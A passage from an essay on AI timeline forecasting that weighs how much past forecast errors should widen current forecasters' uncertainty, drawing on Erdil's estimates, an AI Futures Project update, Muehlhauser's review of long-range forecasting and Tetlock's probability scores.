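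Erdil seems to have already allowed for more uncertainty than the record would add, at least on the early side. A bell curve around 2040 with a spread of 3.3 gives only a 6% chance of full automation before 2029, while Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert by then. Much of that 20% comes from his 10–20% chance of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computing power. The targets differ, since such an AI might still take years to automate physical work, but replacing his distribution with the historical one could make his forecast more confident.

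The historical spread is a reasonable substitute for the missing range when a forecaster gives only a date. When a forecaster gives probabilities, it is better to check how often events fell inside their earlier ranges. By that test, the 2016 survey respondents' ranges needed little widening, while the 2022 respondents' ranges needed a lot.

The AI Futures Project has one recent forecasting failure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that better models and evidence had left them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later they estimated the speed-up of 1.7 times, which even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given a probability of less than 4%. One such miss could be bad luck, or METR's estimate could be too high. Still, the miss is a much better reason to widen their range somewhat than Simon's 1957 predictions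 are.

### How much old long-range forecasts can teach

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser reports finding no study of a large and varied collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that avoided serious flaws. Old forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely came with probabilities. They also usually lacked a simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell a skilful forecast from an easy one.

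The six famous forecasts have most of these faults. None came with a probability, so a miss by a factor of five might have been a confident error or a rough guess. Simon and Kurzweil gave deadlines, which the calculation treats as best guesses. Hut allowed for a wait of more than a hundred years, so his ratio is closer to a maximum.

Treating every forecast as a date can produce absurd results, as Muehlhauser found when he commissioned a study of more than 400 forecasts. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study counted it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

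The best data Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probabilities on political and economic questions. Muehlhauser reads the scores less pessimistically than people often do when they cite this work as showing that forecasts become worthless after five years. Experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for longer ones. The share of variation in outcomes they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. But "longer" mostly meant three to five years, so these scores don't cover forecasts as far ahead as Erdil's date.

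The newer forecasters also know about the earlier forecasters' errors, a difference that no scoring rule can remove. Muehlhauser points out that his colleagues know Tetlock's results when they make their forecasts, which Tetlock's experts could not. Kokotajlo and Erdil likewise know that Simon and the Go specialists were wrong, and may have already corrected for those errors, or over-corrected.

Tetlock's project included questions with 25-year horizons, all due to resolve by 2026. Scores on those questions would be better evidence about a 14-year wait than any number of further quotations about board games.
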